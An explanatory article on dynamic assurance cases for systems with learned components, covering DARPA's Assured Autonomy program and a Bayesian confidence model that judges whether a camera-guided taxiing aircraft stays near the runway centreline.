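# Continual and dynamic assurance cases for systems that learn after deployment

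## What an assurance case is and what DARPA asked it to do

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. They write one before a new system enters service so that a regulator can see why the builders think the system is safe enough and challenge any weak reasoning.

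Most assurance cases describe a system that does not change after approval. This works less well for machine learning, because a neural network gets its behaviour from data, its developers can retrain it after release, and it may meet conditions that its training data never contained. In August 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened a program named Assured Autonomy to develop an assurance case that software re-evaluates while the system runs. Other researchers had started on the problem earlier, and the idea has since spread to cars, medical devices and language models.

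### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Under older rules, a manufacturer mostly had to show that it had followed a prescribed process. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of lecture slides from the University of York, Habli describes a shift towards arguments about the product itself, with a different cause in each industry. The causes include accidents such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, rail privatisation and, later, medical device recalls and the growing complexity of cars. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can be certified, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins.

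*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case as an argument that uses evidence to justify a claim about a system. The claim always has limits. A 2007 British defence standard, quoted in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2017), requires a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Approval therefore covers the system in a particular use and environment and, at least in principle, lapses outside them.

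Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such an argument as a tree. Claims appear as goals. A strategy explains how the author splits one goal into smaller ones, context notes fix what the words refer to, and assumptions record what the author takes as true without proof. The items of evidence, which GSN calls solutions, sit at the bottom. Denney and Pai, who worked on safety arguments at NASA's Ames Research Center, give an example from trials of small unmanned aircraft over thinly populated land, where the team relied on ground radar to keep clear of other traffic. In words, one branch runs roughly like this:

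- Goal 1: the flight operations are safe. Context: the concept of operations, which describes where and how the aircraft will fly.
- Strategy: argue from the safeguards against hazards.
- Goal 2: the safeguards bring every identified hazard down to an acceptable level. Context: the hazard analysis, and a definition of "acceptable". Assumption: the list of hazards is complete and correct.
- Strategy: take the phases of the operation in turn, and within each phase take the hazards in turn.
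- Goal 3: the safeguards deal with a private aircraft that strays across the boundary of the flying area.

Further down, Goal 3 depends on the claim that ground-based surveillance can detect and track intruders, and that claim depends on evidence about the radar.

Suppose, as an invented variation, that the team replaces the radar with a camera and a neural network that detects other aircraft in the images. The network is a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The engineers train it on images from summer flights and test it on other summer images held back from training, and it detects nearly all the aircraft. The test report goes into the tree as a solution. The argument from that report to the goal above it depends on two assumptions, that images in flight will resemble the test images and that the network on the aircraft is the one the engineers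 tested.

The regulator approves the case in September. In January snow covers the ground, the network starts to miss pale aircraft against a pale background, and the first assumption is false. The test report is still an accurate record of the summer test, but it no longer supports the goal. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because it is a reliable guide only if most future data resembles past data. They also expect fielded systems to encounter new states because there are so many possible ones.

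### Three kinds of change after approval

Snow changes the environment but leaves the network the same. The second assumption, about which network is on board, fails in other ways.

If the team collects winter images and retrains the network over a weekend, the aircraft flies on Monday with a component that nobody tested in September. Retraining changes the network between periods of use. The new version may do better on snow but worse at spotting gliders, so the old test report no longer applies. Because the new version stays fixed after training, engineers can test it and replace the evidence before they release it.

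Online learning removes that pause, because a controller that adjusts its own parameters in flight has no finished version to test. The argument then has to cover the learning process itself, perhaps by relying on limits to how far an update can change the controller's behaviour, or on a simple, trusted backup that can take over.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy distinguish changes to an autonomous system, such as updates to its machine learning models, from changes in its operating environment, and expect autonomous systems to face more change in operation than other systems do. Under this division, retraining and online learning are both changes to the system. Much of the literature groups them with environmental change under words like "adaptive" and "evolving", which makes it hard to know which changes a "dynamic" case can handle. Software that compares camera images with the training data can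 detect snow that was absent from that data, but not a change to the network's weights. After retraining, the software also needs the new training data, or it will keep flagging snow that the network can now handle.

### Monitors, unfamiliar inputs and bow-ties

A runtime monitor is software that checks a condition while the system operates. Some conditions are simple, such as whether the aircraft is below a given height, but others need statistics. One example is checking for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data on which developers trained a component. A monitor for such inputs typically scores how far each new image is from the training images and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. An alarm indicates that an image is unfamiliar, but the network may still process that image correctly, and it may fail on a familiar image that triggers no alarm. A low threshold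 makes the aircraft repeatedly abandon flights unnecessarily, while a high one causes the monitor to miss unfamiliar conditions such as snow.

With a monitor in place, engineers can use conditional evidence, which supports a claim only while stated, monitored conditions hold. For example, the claim "the network finds intruders" becomes "the network finds intruders as long as the monitor reports familiar images", and software can check that condition during flight.

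Safety engineers draw a bow-tie diagram to show how an accident would unfold, which a tree of claims does not show. Threats go on the left, for example a private aircraft that wanders into the flying area. The hazardous event goes in the middle, here two aircraft too close together. The consequences go on the right, the worst of which is a mid-air collision. Engineers mark safeguards, called barriers, along the lines connecting these. Barriers on the left should stop a threat from becoming the hazardous event, and those on the right should stop the event from causing harm. Engineers can also mark escalation factors, which weaken a barrier, and add further barriers against those factors.

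The diagram doubles as a risk calculation. Denney and Pai define residual risk as the probability of a consequence times its severity. A path through the diagram has the joint probability of everything on it, that is, of the threat occurring and each barrier on the way failing. The consequence happens if at least one path runs to the end, so for two paths A and B

P(consequence) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

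An invented example shows where runtime data could enter the risk calculation. Suppose an intruder appears on 1 flight in 100, the detector misses it 1 time in 10, and the last-moment avoidance manoeuvre fails 1 time in 10. If these events are independent, that path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight. If snow raises the miss rate to 1 in 2, the probability becomes 1 in 2,000, five times as high. An operator who tracks the miss rate can recompute the risk with the new value. But the events may not be independent. If the manoeuvre depends on the same camera as the detector, snow defeats both barriers at once, and multiplying the probabilities greatly underestimates the risk.

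### The 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting observations like these to the argument itself. The four-page paper works from an aviation example to a set of principles and a lifecycle, then lists the elements a formal version would need. Later work treats it as the origin of the idea. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the three with coining the notion, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits them with presenting it first.

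Habli's slides, based on the paper, describe the proposal and the reason for it. A safety argument depends on a particular design, a particular configuration and environment, a list of hazards, estimates of risk, and claims about how well the safeguards work, all of which can change and often do. This problem predates machine learning. Habli shows pages from a Boeing 757 handbook beside the same pages annotated by pilots, so crews were already working from something other than the official text. He also quotes the inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

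The remedy is a cycle of four steps that Habli calls Identify, Monitor, Analyse and Respond. Engineers first identify assurance deficits, which are points where the argument rests on something uncertain. They assign each deficit one or more assurance variables, which are observable quantities of the system or its environment, such as the density of air traffic. They then monitor these variables by collecting data over a set period. In the analysis, software or people check the data against thresholds and update their confidence in the claims that depend on them. Since claims support other claims, a loss of confidence in one must be reflected in those it supports, and Habli suggests Bayesian reasoning as a way to compute this. The response may be a change to the system, its environment or the argument. The cycle uses maintenance records and incident reports as well as operational data, so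 it could take months as well as seconds.

What makes the scheme more than good housekeeping is the update rule, which ties a monitored condition to a planned change in the argument. Habli gives two examples in a half-formal notation. Simplified, they read:

- not (traffic density < n) ⇒ remove the branch of the argument that depends on this assumption
- confidence in claim X < n ⇒ for each item of evidence behind X, create an urgent task for an engineer to inspect it

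The traffic rule edits the argument automatically, while the confidence rule leaves it unchanged and alerts an engineer. Neither rule specifies what the aircraft should do in the meantime, and removing a branch leaves the goal above it without support. Habli wants the choice of rule to depend on how urgent the situation is and how much automation is available. He leaves open whether rewriting arguments this way needs a new theory.

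*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional view that conflicts with updating a case during operation. On this view, a case exists to give enough confidence for approval, so it should rarely need updating, and if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid from the start. This objection has some force, because a case that changes whenever events contradict it may end up only describing what has happened. But a case built on conditional evidence states in advance when its support will lapse, so removing a branch under those conditions follows the approved argument rather than correcting a mistake in it.

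That reply covers only the conditions that somebody thought to monitor. Habli answers that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse, or given low priority. This seems fair for organisations that file incident reports, but it is less reassuring for a neural network, which can fail on one kind of image without any earlier sign that a person would recognise.

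*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* makes a more practical criticism, that the foundational work does not explain how to define the monitors, collect the information, link violations to the case or respond to them. The two rules do sketch a link and a response, but they depend on the threshold n, and the slides give no method for choosing it. Nine years later, Denney and Pai (2024) addressed part of this gap in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. In December 2025, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) still reported that practical applications were scarce.

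### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA started from the view that testing alone cannot establish confidence in an autonomous vehicle. *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing by the program's manager, Neema (2017), cites a RAND Corporation estimate that the traditional approach would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Comparing an autonomous system's accident rate with that of the human-operated system it replaces would also take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, according to the program announcement (DARPA, 2017). Simulation reduces the number of trials, but DARPA judged that it gives very little confidence about rare and severe events.

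Neema illustrated the gap with brakes. Engineers can assure a brake-by-wire system that a driver operates, but not an automatic one that avoids collisions using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the car's dynamics. The example combines two problems, since a network can stay unchanged after training while an adaptive controller may keep learning on the road.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page describes the program's goal as continual assurance. Engineers provisionally assure at design time that the system is safe and functions correctly. Once in operation, the system is continuously monitored and re-evaluated, and the assurance is revised as the system or its surroundings change. DARPA explicitly wanted to drop the assumption that a system does not learn once it is in service.

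DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Teams in Design for Assurance were to build tools for verifying and testing systems with learned parts. Those in Assurance Monitoring and Control worked on runtime monitors, on enforcing safety constraints, and on algorithms that respect such constraints as they learn. The Dynamic Assurance teams had to give assurance cases a formal meaning, so that software could check their validity and compute confidence in them during operation. Teams in Integration and Experimentation Platforms supplied the vehicles and the challenge problems. Contractors in that area could not win work in the other three, which kept the people running the trials separate from those who built the tools.

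The camera network from earlier illustrates what the teams were meant to give each other. A design team establishes that the network finds intruders in familiar images and gives this result to the Dynamic Assurance team as conditional evidence. It may also tell the monitoring team which condition to watch. The monitoring team builds a detector for unfamiliar images, installs it on the platform, and supplies its readings as monitored evidence. The Dynamic Assurance team combines both kinds of evidence in one assurance case and deploys it on the vehicle. The case's software then re-evaluates the claim as readings come in.

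Neema planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, from May 2018 to April 2022. His hypothetical platform was an autonomous ship. In the first phase, it would learn to recognise other vessels and obey the collision regulations. In the second, it would use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to learn how to pursue an evading vessel. In the third, it would learn the dynamics of both ships, and the demonstration would move from simulation to a physical stand-in. Learning its own dynamics comes closest to online learning, but Neema does not specify whether the ship would do this while under way.

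He also gave targets, which he labelled as illustrations. Bidders were to propose metrics of their own along the same lines.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
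| Monitoring overhead | none stated | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | none stated | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 times as many | 0.01 times | 0.001 times |

Dimensions here are roughly the number of variables needed to describe the system's state, and overhead is relative to the system's normal use of computing resources. The last row sets the boldest target, since it would leave between 10 and 100 physical trials. The dynamic assurance target of a thousand items of conditional evidence is odd because it measures size, and a case could reach it while giving badly wrong answers. None of the four rows sets a target for how closely the confidence a case reports in operation should match how often the system really fails.

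### What DARPA reported

The first phase ended with demonstrations in the air, on land and under water, one more testbed than Neema had anticipated. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the fullest official account. Teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing on a small aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

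On land, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle centre on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL's tools first searched for situations in which a learned component would behave badly, and the researchers then reproduced those situations in simulation to confirm the danger. In the physical trial, a learned component sorted laser readings into ground and not-ground so that the vehicle could follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. HRL had computer-checked proofs of safety for a mathematical model of the components, and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model. The proofs are conditional evidence, because they hold for the vehicle only while it agrees with the model.

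Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an unmanned submersible that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. According to DARPA, the learned component cut the mission's time and energy "significantly", and HRL's method brought "significant performance improvements" over a baseline, but the account gives no figures for either. It describes vehicles that noticed a problem and reacted to it, but does not report any assurance case changing during a run, any retraining between runs or any learning during them. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be fit for real-world use, and set the second phase to work on scale, hazard coverage and robustness to changes in the environment.

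Searches found no final report for the program as a whole and no results against the 2017 targets, though the teams' contract reports or DARPA's budget documents may contain some. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the program's goals but gives no results, although it dates from May 2022, a month after the planned end. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, in the Defense Department's technical archive, lists an architecture and toolbox for assurance, workshops, publications and a competition in verifying neural networks. The tools have a public portal, also named Assured Autonomy, as DARPA had promised at the start. By June 2022, Neema was managing ANSR, a newer DARPA program on systems that combine symbolic reasoning with learning, according to ExecutiveGov (2022).

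HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists HRL's project on assurance cases as a contract of up to $12.6 million that began in May 2018 and lasted six years and four months, well past the program's planned end.

Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Army's research laboratory, credit the program with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring. They do not credit it with advances in the dynamic assurance case, which was supposed to combine the resulting proofs and monitors. The individual teams' papers are a better source of evidence on that. Ellis and colleagues add that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until the community works out how such methods fit into ordinary systems engineering.

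## A confidence score for a taxiing aircraft

The small aircraft in the first phase of DARPA's program had to follow a runway's centerline without a pilot steering. Denney and Pai, two of the three people who proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015, worked on it with Erfan Asaadi. They wanted to know whether onboard software could compute the probability that a claim in the assurance case was true, and whether the aircraft could act on the result. Their papers identify the system's supplier only as an industrial collaborator. It was probably Boeing, which worked on the taxiing aircraft with SGT, the researchers' employer at the time.

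Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe a system in which a camera on the wing points towards the nose and films the runway. Each frame, 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, goes to a convolutional neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error, or offset, which is the distance in metres from the nose wheel to the centreline, negative when the aircraft is to the left. It also estimates the heading error, which is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the direction of the runway. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

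The company's engineers trained the network on images labelled with the correct answers, and it does not change while the aircraft taxis. The experiments therefore cover changes in the environment, such as cloud or a different angle of the sun, but not retraining between runs or online learning.

For safety, the aircraft must not run off the side of the runway. The company also consulted working pilots about how closely the aircraft should follow the line, and the limit for this type is 2 m to either side. The team concentrated on that limit because an aircraft that stays within it is unlikely to reach the edge. In their 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues add a competing goal, that the aircraft should not stop too often. The team did not analyze collisions with objects on the runway.

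### Putting a probability on a claim

An assurance measure is the probability that a stated system property holds, given current observations. Here the property is that the true offset is less than 2 m, and the measure is

Pr(|true offset| < 2 m).

The same property appears as a claim in the assurance case, which is how the number connects to the argument.

Earlier researchers mostly computed confidence in an assurance case from the structure of its argument. Asaadi and colleagues object that such scores rely on subjective data, which makes them hard to validate in a repeatable way. They model the aircraft instead, so that engineers can compare the model's output with measured positions. This approach covers less of the assurance case, because they compute measures only for properties they can reasonably quantify. A claim such as "the list of hazards is complete" would still be argued in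 words.

An assurance measure is much like a runtime monitor, but it gives a probability, combines several sources of information (including monitors), and predicts a short time ahead.

### A model of the network's error

The team's first attempt dealt with the network alone. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), presented at a conference in 2019, Asaadi, Denney and Pai treat the network as a sensor and try to predict its error. On a real runway, the software cannot observe this error directly because it has no access to the true offset. A flight simulator provides the true offset, so the team used one to learn how the error varies from image to image.

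They chose a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at a new point from its values at known points, assuming that nearby points have similar values. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the known points. Here each point is an image, and the quantity is the network's error on that image.

An invented example with one known image shows how this works. Suppose that before it has any data the model assumes an average error of zero with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that the network's error on the known image is 0.5 m. If r is the correlation that the model assigns between the known image and a new one, then for the new image

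predicted error = 0.5 × r metres

standard deviation = √(1 − r²) metres.

For a very similar image, with r = 0.9, the prediction is 0.45 m with a standard deviation of 0.44 m. For an unfamiliar image, with r = 0.1, it is 0.05 m with a standard deviation of almost 1 m, so the known image is almost no help in predicting the new error. With many known images, the predicted errors are K(X′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ E, where E lists the known errors and each K is a table of covariances, which measure how closely the errors on two images vary together.

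Gaussian processes work poorly on data as large as raw images, so the team took values from one of the network's later layers, compressed them, and picked a representative sample by clustering.

The network in this trial was trained on simulated images of clear weather at noon. The team ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and used 600 of them to train the Gaussian process. On other images from the same two settings, the network's actual error fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, and within two standard deviations 91% of the time. A normal distribution would give about 68% and 95%. Asaadi and colleagues call this reasonably accurate, although errors fell outside two standard deviations nearly twice as often as they would under a normal distribution.

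The standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog, and in clear weather at six in the evening. The authors suggest using this rise as a runtime signal that the images no longer resemble the training data. But in one run at noon in clear weather, the uncertainty was also high for roughly the first 350 of 1,200 images, and some of the actual errors still fell outside the two-standard-deviation band. The authors suspect that their 600 samples covered that stretch of runway poorly. They also acknowledge that, because the Gaussian process uses the network's own features, it will treat two very different images as alike if the network gives them similar features.

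Even a perfect error model would not settle the claim about the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is 1.9 m to the right of the line and points 3 degrees further right, and the network estimates both correctly. At 25 knots, the speed in Denney and Pai's later version of the example, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 0.7 m per second and crosses the 2 m limit in about 0.15 seconds. Its path after that depends on the controller and the aircraft's momentum. The Gaussian process uses one image at a time and includes neither. The 2019 paper lists the link between the network's error and the aircraft's position as future work, and the 2020 paper addresses it.

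### A model of the whole aircraft

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means one variable influences another, and tables of probabilities specify how. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram for each moment and adds arrows from one moment to the next. Asaadi and colleagues built one with five variables.

| Variable | Available while taxiing | Values |
|---|---|---|
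| True offset | No | 9 intervals, with boundaries at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side, out to the runway edges |
| Network's estimate of the offset | Yes | 6 intervals, with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 m, out to the runway edges |
| Network's estimate of the heading error | Yes | 3 intervals: −20 to −3, −3 to 3 and 3 to 20 degrees |
| Outlier alarm | Yes | On or off |
| Camera image | Yes | Pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 |

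All the arrows that matter for the claim point to the true offset, and three of them start one time step earlier. The previous true offset influences the present one because an aircraft cannot jump sideways. The network's two estimates from the previous step influence it because the controller used them to steer. These last two arrows let the model account for the controller without simulating it. If the aircraft is to the right of the line but the network places it to the left, the controller will steer further right, and a well-fitted model will shift probability to the right as well.

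The other two arrows start from the current image and the current outlier alarm, which represents a runtime monitor for out-of-distribution inputs. The team could not tell from the description of the aircraft whether it had such a monitor, and added one because the 2019 work had shown that unusual images disrupt the network. The image counts as evidence of the aircraft's position unless the alarm is on, in which case the image is no longer reliable and the model has to rely more on what came before.

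To fit the step from one moment to the next, the team used simulated runs with known true offsets to estimate how often each combination of previous offset and previous estimates led to each new offset. There are 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations, each with nine probabilities. The team started from a uniform prior, which treats the nine intervals as equally likely until data favour some of them. According to the paper, an advantage of this prior is that the model returns to an even spread when the observations differ from the data used to fit it.

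For the arrow from the image, the team needed a method that took less computation than a Gaussian process. They trained 280 decision trees on simulator images labelled with the true offset. Each tree sorts an image into one of the nine intervals through a branching series of simple tests on the pixel values, and the trees' combined output is used as a probability for each interval. The confidence model therefore has its own learned component, which uses the same camera as the network it is meant to check.

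The model makes a forecast by moving its probabilities forward in time. The probability that the aircraft will be in interval x one step from now is

Pr(next = x) = Σ Pr(next = x | now = y, latest estimates) × Pr(now = y),

where the sum runs over the nine intervals y. Repeating the step takes the forecast further ahead. The team used six steps of 0.33 seconds, about 2 seconds in all, because the aircraft would need roughly that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. With no new images to correct it, the forecast should become less certain at every step.

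### The 30% rule

The team decided to count the claim as false once the probability that the aircraft is 2 m or more from the line reaches 30%.

The table below applies the rule to invented probabilities. The first column of numbers is the model's current output, and the second is a forecast for one second later. The third is the even spread the model uses when its observations provide no information.

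| True offset | Now | One second ahead | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m left | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1.43 to 2 m left | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 to 1.43 m left | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.28 to 0.85 m left | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Within 0.28 m | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.28 to 0.85 m right | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 to 1.43 m right | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 1.43 to 2 m right | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
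| More than 2 m right | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| **Probability within 2 m** | **0.95** | **0.66** | **0.78** |
| **Probability beyond 2 m** | **0.05** | **0.34** | **0.22** |
| **Claim** | **holds** | **fails** | **holds** |

The assurance measure is the sum of the seven middle rows. It is now 0.95, close to the value the paper reports for one test run, and the claim holds. The forecast probability of being beyond the limit one second ahead is 0.34. If the software also applies the rule to the forecast, it gets one second of warning.

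The last column shows a weakness in the rule. Seven of the nine intervals lie within the 2 m limit, so an even spread of probability across all nine gives a probability of 7/9, or 0.78, of being within it. The claim then holds even though the model's output gives no information about the aircraft's position. This happens because the two outer intervals cover most of the width of a runway but count for no more than the narrow ones in the middle. At the company's prompting, the team also computed the measure for a tighter limit of 1.43 m. Only five intervals lie within that limit, so an even spread would give a probability of 4/9, or 0.44, of exceeding it, and the claim would fail under a 30% rule. The paper's stated criterion uses 2 m.

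The company's engineers helped to set the 30% figure by judgement, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against the nuisance of frequent stops. It measures something different from the illustrative safety target that Denney and Pai later used, which was one sideways runway departure per million taxi operations. The 30% applies at a single moment to a line well inside the runway's edge, and an aircraft that crosses the line usually has room to recover. To convert one figure into the other, engineers would need to know how often the aircraft crosses the line and how often it then fails to recover.

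Asaadi and colleagues used a simple model for that last step, which estimated the likelihood of leaving the runway from the assurance measure and the aircraft's current state. The estimate and the thresholds determined which of three commands (stop, slow down or continue) went to the contingency management system, the part of the aircraft that responds to trouble. They described this as a first version and wanted to replace it with a more principled method for decisions under uncertainty. Others in the program tried a different response on the same platform, in which a trusted fallback takes over the steering.

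The crew supervising the tests had a display of the forecast, the probability of a violation, the outlier alarm and the chosen action. In the 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues show this display during runs with a runway intersection with no centreline, a centreline that is hard to see, and shadows across the runway. The slides give no figures for how often the commands were right.

### What the simulator tests found

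The team collected images by automated screen capture from a commercial flight simulator while the aircraft taxied at constant speed. They varied the weather between clear and overcast, and the time of day from 07:30 to 14:00. Some runways had partly obscured centrelines. The company supplied two variants of the network, with the same design but different training data, and the team built a confidence model for each, using about 37,000 images. The team had no access to the networks' training images, so they took new samples from the same simulated conditions. They then tested both the aircraft's system and the confidence model under combinations of weather and time not used to build either.

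The paper reports sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of moments with the aircraft actually within 2 m that the software classified correctly. Specificity is the same measure for moments with the aircraft actually beyond 2 m, and it is more important for safety. The team classified each moment by whether the network's estimate was above or below 2 m for the aircraft's own system, and by the 30% rule for the confidence model.

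| Network trained on | Test conditions | System: sensitivity | System: specificity | Model: sensitivity | Model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
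| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The most striking result is in the fourth row, where a network trained only in clear weather was tested under cloud. For every 100 moments when the aircraft was too far from the line, the network's estimate showed this in one and the confidence model detected 99. The network's sensitivity of 1 is not reassuring, because a broken gauge that always showed the aircraft near the line would also score 1, with a specificity of 0 compared with the network's 0.01. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the system's estimates may be biased in these conditions.

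Catching those violations also meant raising false alarms. The model's sensitivity in the same test was 0.8, so it wrongly raised an alarm at one in five of the moments when the aircraft was where it should be. If the aircraft stopped at every false alarm, it would fail the goal of not stopping too often.

The last row is harder to explain. The weather was clear, as in the network's training data, and it was late morning, but the network missed four violations in five. The confidence model did far better but still missed one in five, which gave it its lowest specificity in the table. The change from clear to overcast weather therefore cannot explain every failure, and a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar weather might not have raised an alert.

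### Does the confidence model deserve confidence?

The authors are "cautiously optimistic" that the model represents the system reasonably well, and they say their validation is not exhaustive. Several reasons justify at least that much caution.

The images used to train the network, train the confidence model and run the tests all came from one simulator. The tests were still meaningful because they included new weather and new times of day, but any difference between the simulator's images and a real camera's would be missing from all three stages. Dirt on the lens, glare from a wet surface or worn paint could cause the network and the decision trees to fail together, giving the aircraft a wrong estimate of its position with a high confidence score. The three rows of perfect scores may partly reflect this shared source. The table also gives proportions without the number of violations,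 so a reader cannot tell how much evidence a score of 1 represents.

The table also uses different thresholds for the two methods. The network's result counted as a violation only when its single best estimate exceeded 2 m, while the confidence model's result counted as one at a 30% probability of exceeding 2 m. A lower threshold catches more violations and causes more false alarms, which is the pattern in the fourth row. Part of the gain probably comes from the threshold rather than from a better estimate of the aircraft's position, although a difference between 0.01 and 0.99 seems too large for that to be the whole explanation.

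Even if the model's 280 decision trees and table of probabilities locate the aircraft better than the network does, the company did not steer by them, partly because the model places the aircraft in one of nine intervals. That is too coarse for smooth steering but adequate for a decision to stop. Asaadi and colleagues insist that they are comparing the whole system with a model of that system, not the model with the network. They think the model is most useful in unfamiliar situations, where it spreads its probability over several positions while the network gives a single number that may be wrong. The arithmetic of the even spread shows that spreading the probability helps only if the intervals and the threshold suit each other.

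The tests also don't check whether the probabilities are right, which matters most for an assurance case. If the model gives 95% on a thousand occasions, the aircraft should be within 2 m on about 950 of them. The 2019 paper checked the Gaussian process this way and found 91% instead of 95%. For the later model, the table reduces every probability to a yes or a no before scoring it. A model can make excellent decisions at a threshold of 30% and still give misleading probabilities everywhere else.

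The authors accept that the confidence model itself needs assurance, since it is another piece of software on the aircraft. They propose applying their own method to it, using the model's sensitivity and specificity as assurance measures. They also argue that the model is simple enough for people to inspect and for formal verification tools to analyse. This is persuasive for the table of 162 combinations, which an engineer could read in an afternoon, but less so for 280 decision trees whose input is an image of 216,000 values. The authors defer the correctness of the software and the consistency between the model and the rest of the assurance case. They report that getting enough useful data was one of the main difficulties.

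Evidence from real runways would help with the first of these problems. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames. That may well be a different network, though, and a successful demonstration would not validate this confidence model.

### A number that changes during the mission, an argument that waits

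While the aircraft taxis, the assurance measure changes with every new set of observations, but the argument in the assurance case stays the same. Asaadi and colleagues chose this division because the two have different users. Software on the aircraft uses the measure to decide whether to stop, so it must be able to compute the measure quickly. The argument exists mainly to convince people. Rewriting it during operation is possible in principle, but Asaadi and colleagues think it makes more sense to do so between missions, at well-defined points.

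The forecast covers about 2 seconds, which is too short for a regulator or engineer to read a revised argument. If software revised the argument anyway, the aircraft would be operating under reasoning that nobody had approved. Denney and colleagues later called the two cycles an inner loop, for updates during missions, and an outer loop, for updates between missions.

The fixed argument has to cover changes in the confidence measure. It can do this with conditional evidence, where the claim is that the aircraft is safe as long as the measure stays above its threshold and the aircraft stops when it does not. A drop below the threshold then triggers a response that is already in the approved argument. By 2023 the group's software could also colour the claims in the diagram green, orange or red during operation, according to monitored data, without needing to change the argument's wording or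 structure. A claim that depends on several others turns green only if all of them are green.

The inner loop is dynamic in the limited sense that the model updates its estimate of the aircraft's position during a mission. The fitted probabilities it uses for those updates stay fixed. They describe how the aircraft moves when a particular network and controller steer it. Retraining the network, as another team did after its own tests on this aircraft, could change the pattern of its errors, so engineers would have to check the confidence model again and perhaps refit it. If the network learned while taxiing, the fitted probabilities could become wrong partway down the runway, and the model doesn't represent such a change.

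*Dynamic Assurance Cases: A Pathway to Trusted Autonomy* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, *IEEE Computer*, December 2020) sets out a broader design, with a system architecture for autonomous systems that have learned components and dynamic assurance cases as a general framework for justifying confidence in them. *Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mashkoor, Arcaini and Gargantini, 2020), the introduction to that issue, describes the framework as a combination of static assurance artifacts and assurance measures. Judging by other publications from Denney's group, the static artifacts include the structured argument and the safety architecture, a model of hazards and barriers built from bow-tie diagrams. The assurance measures supply the values that change in operation.

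Mashkoor and colleagues present the article as an answer to components that change through continuous learning or retraining, and report that the team evaluated it on autonomous taxiing. In the team's published taxiing experiments, the network did not learn and was not retrained during a run, so the results support the approach for a changing environment but leave open whether it works for continuous learning or retraining. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a German project's report, credits the article with assurance cases that software can execute and evaluate during operation. That description is generous for the 2020 experiments, in which the software evaluated one probability attached to one claim.

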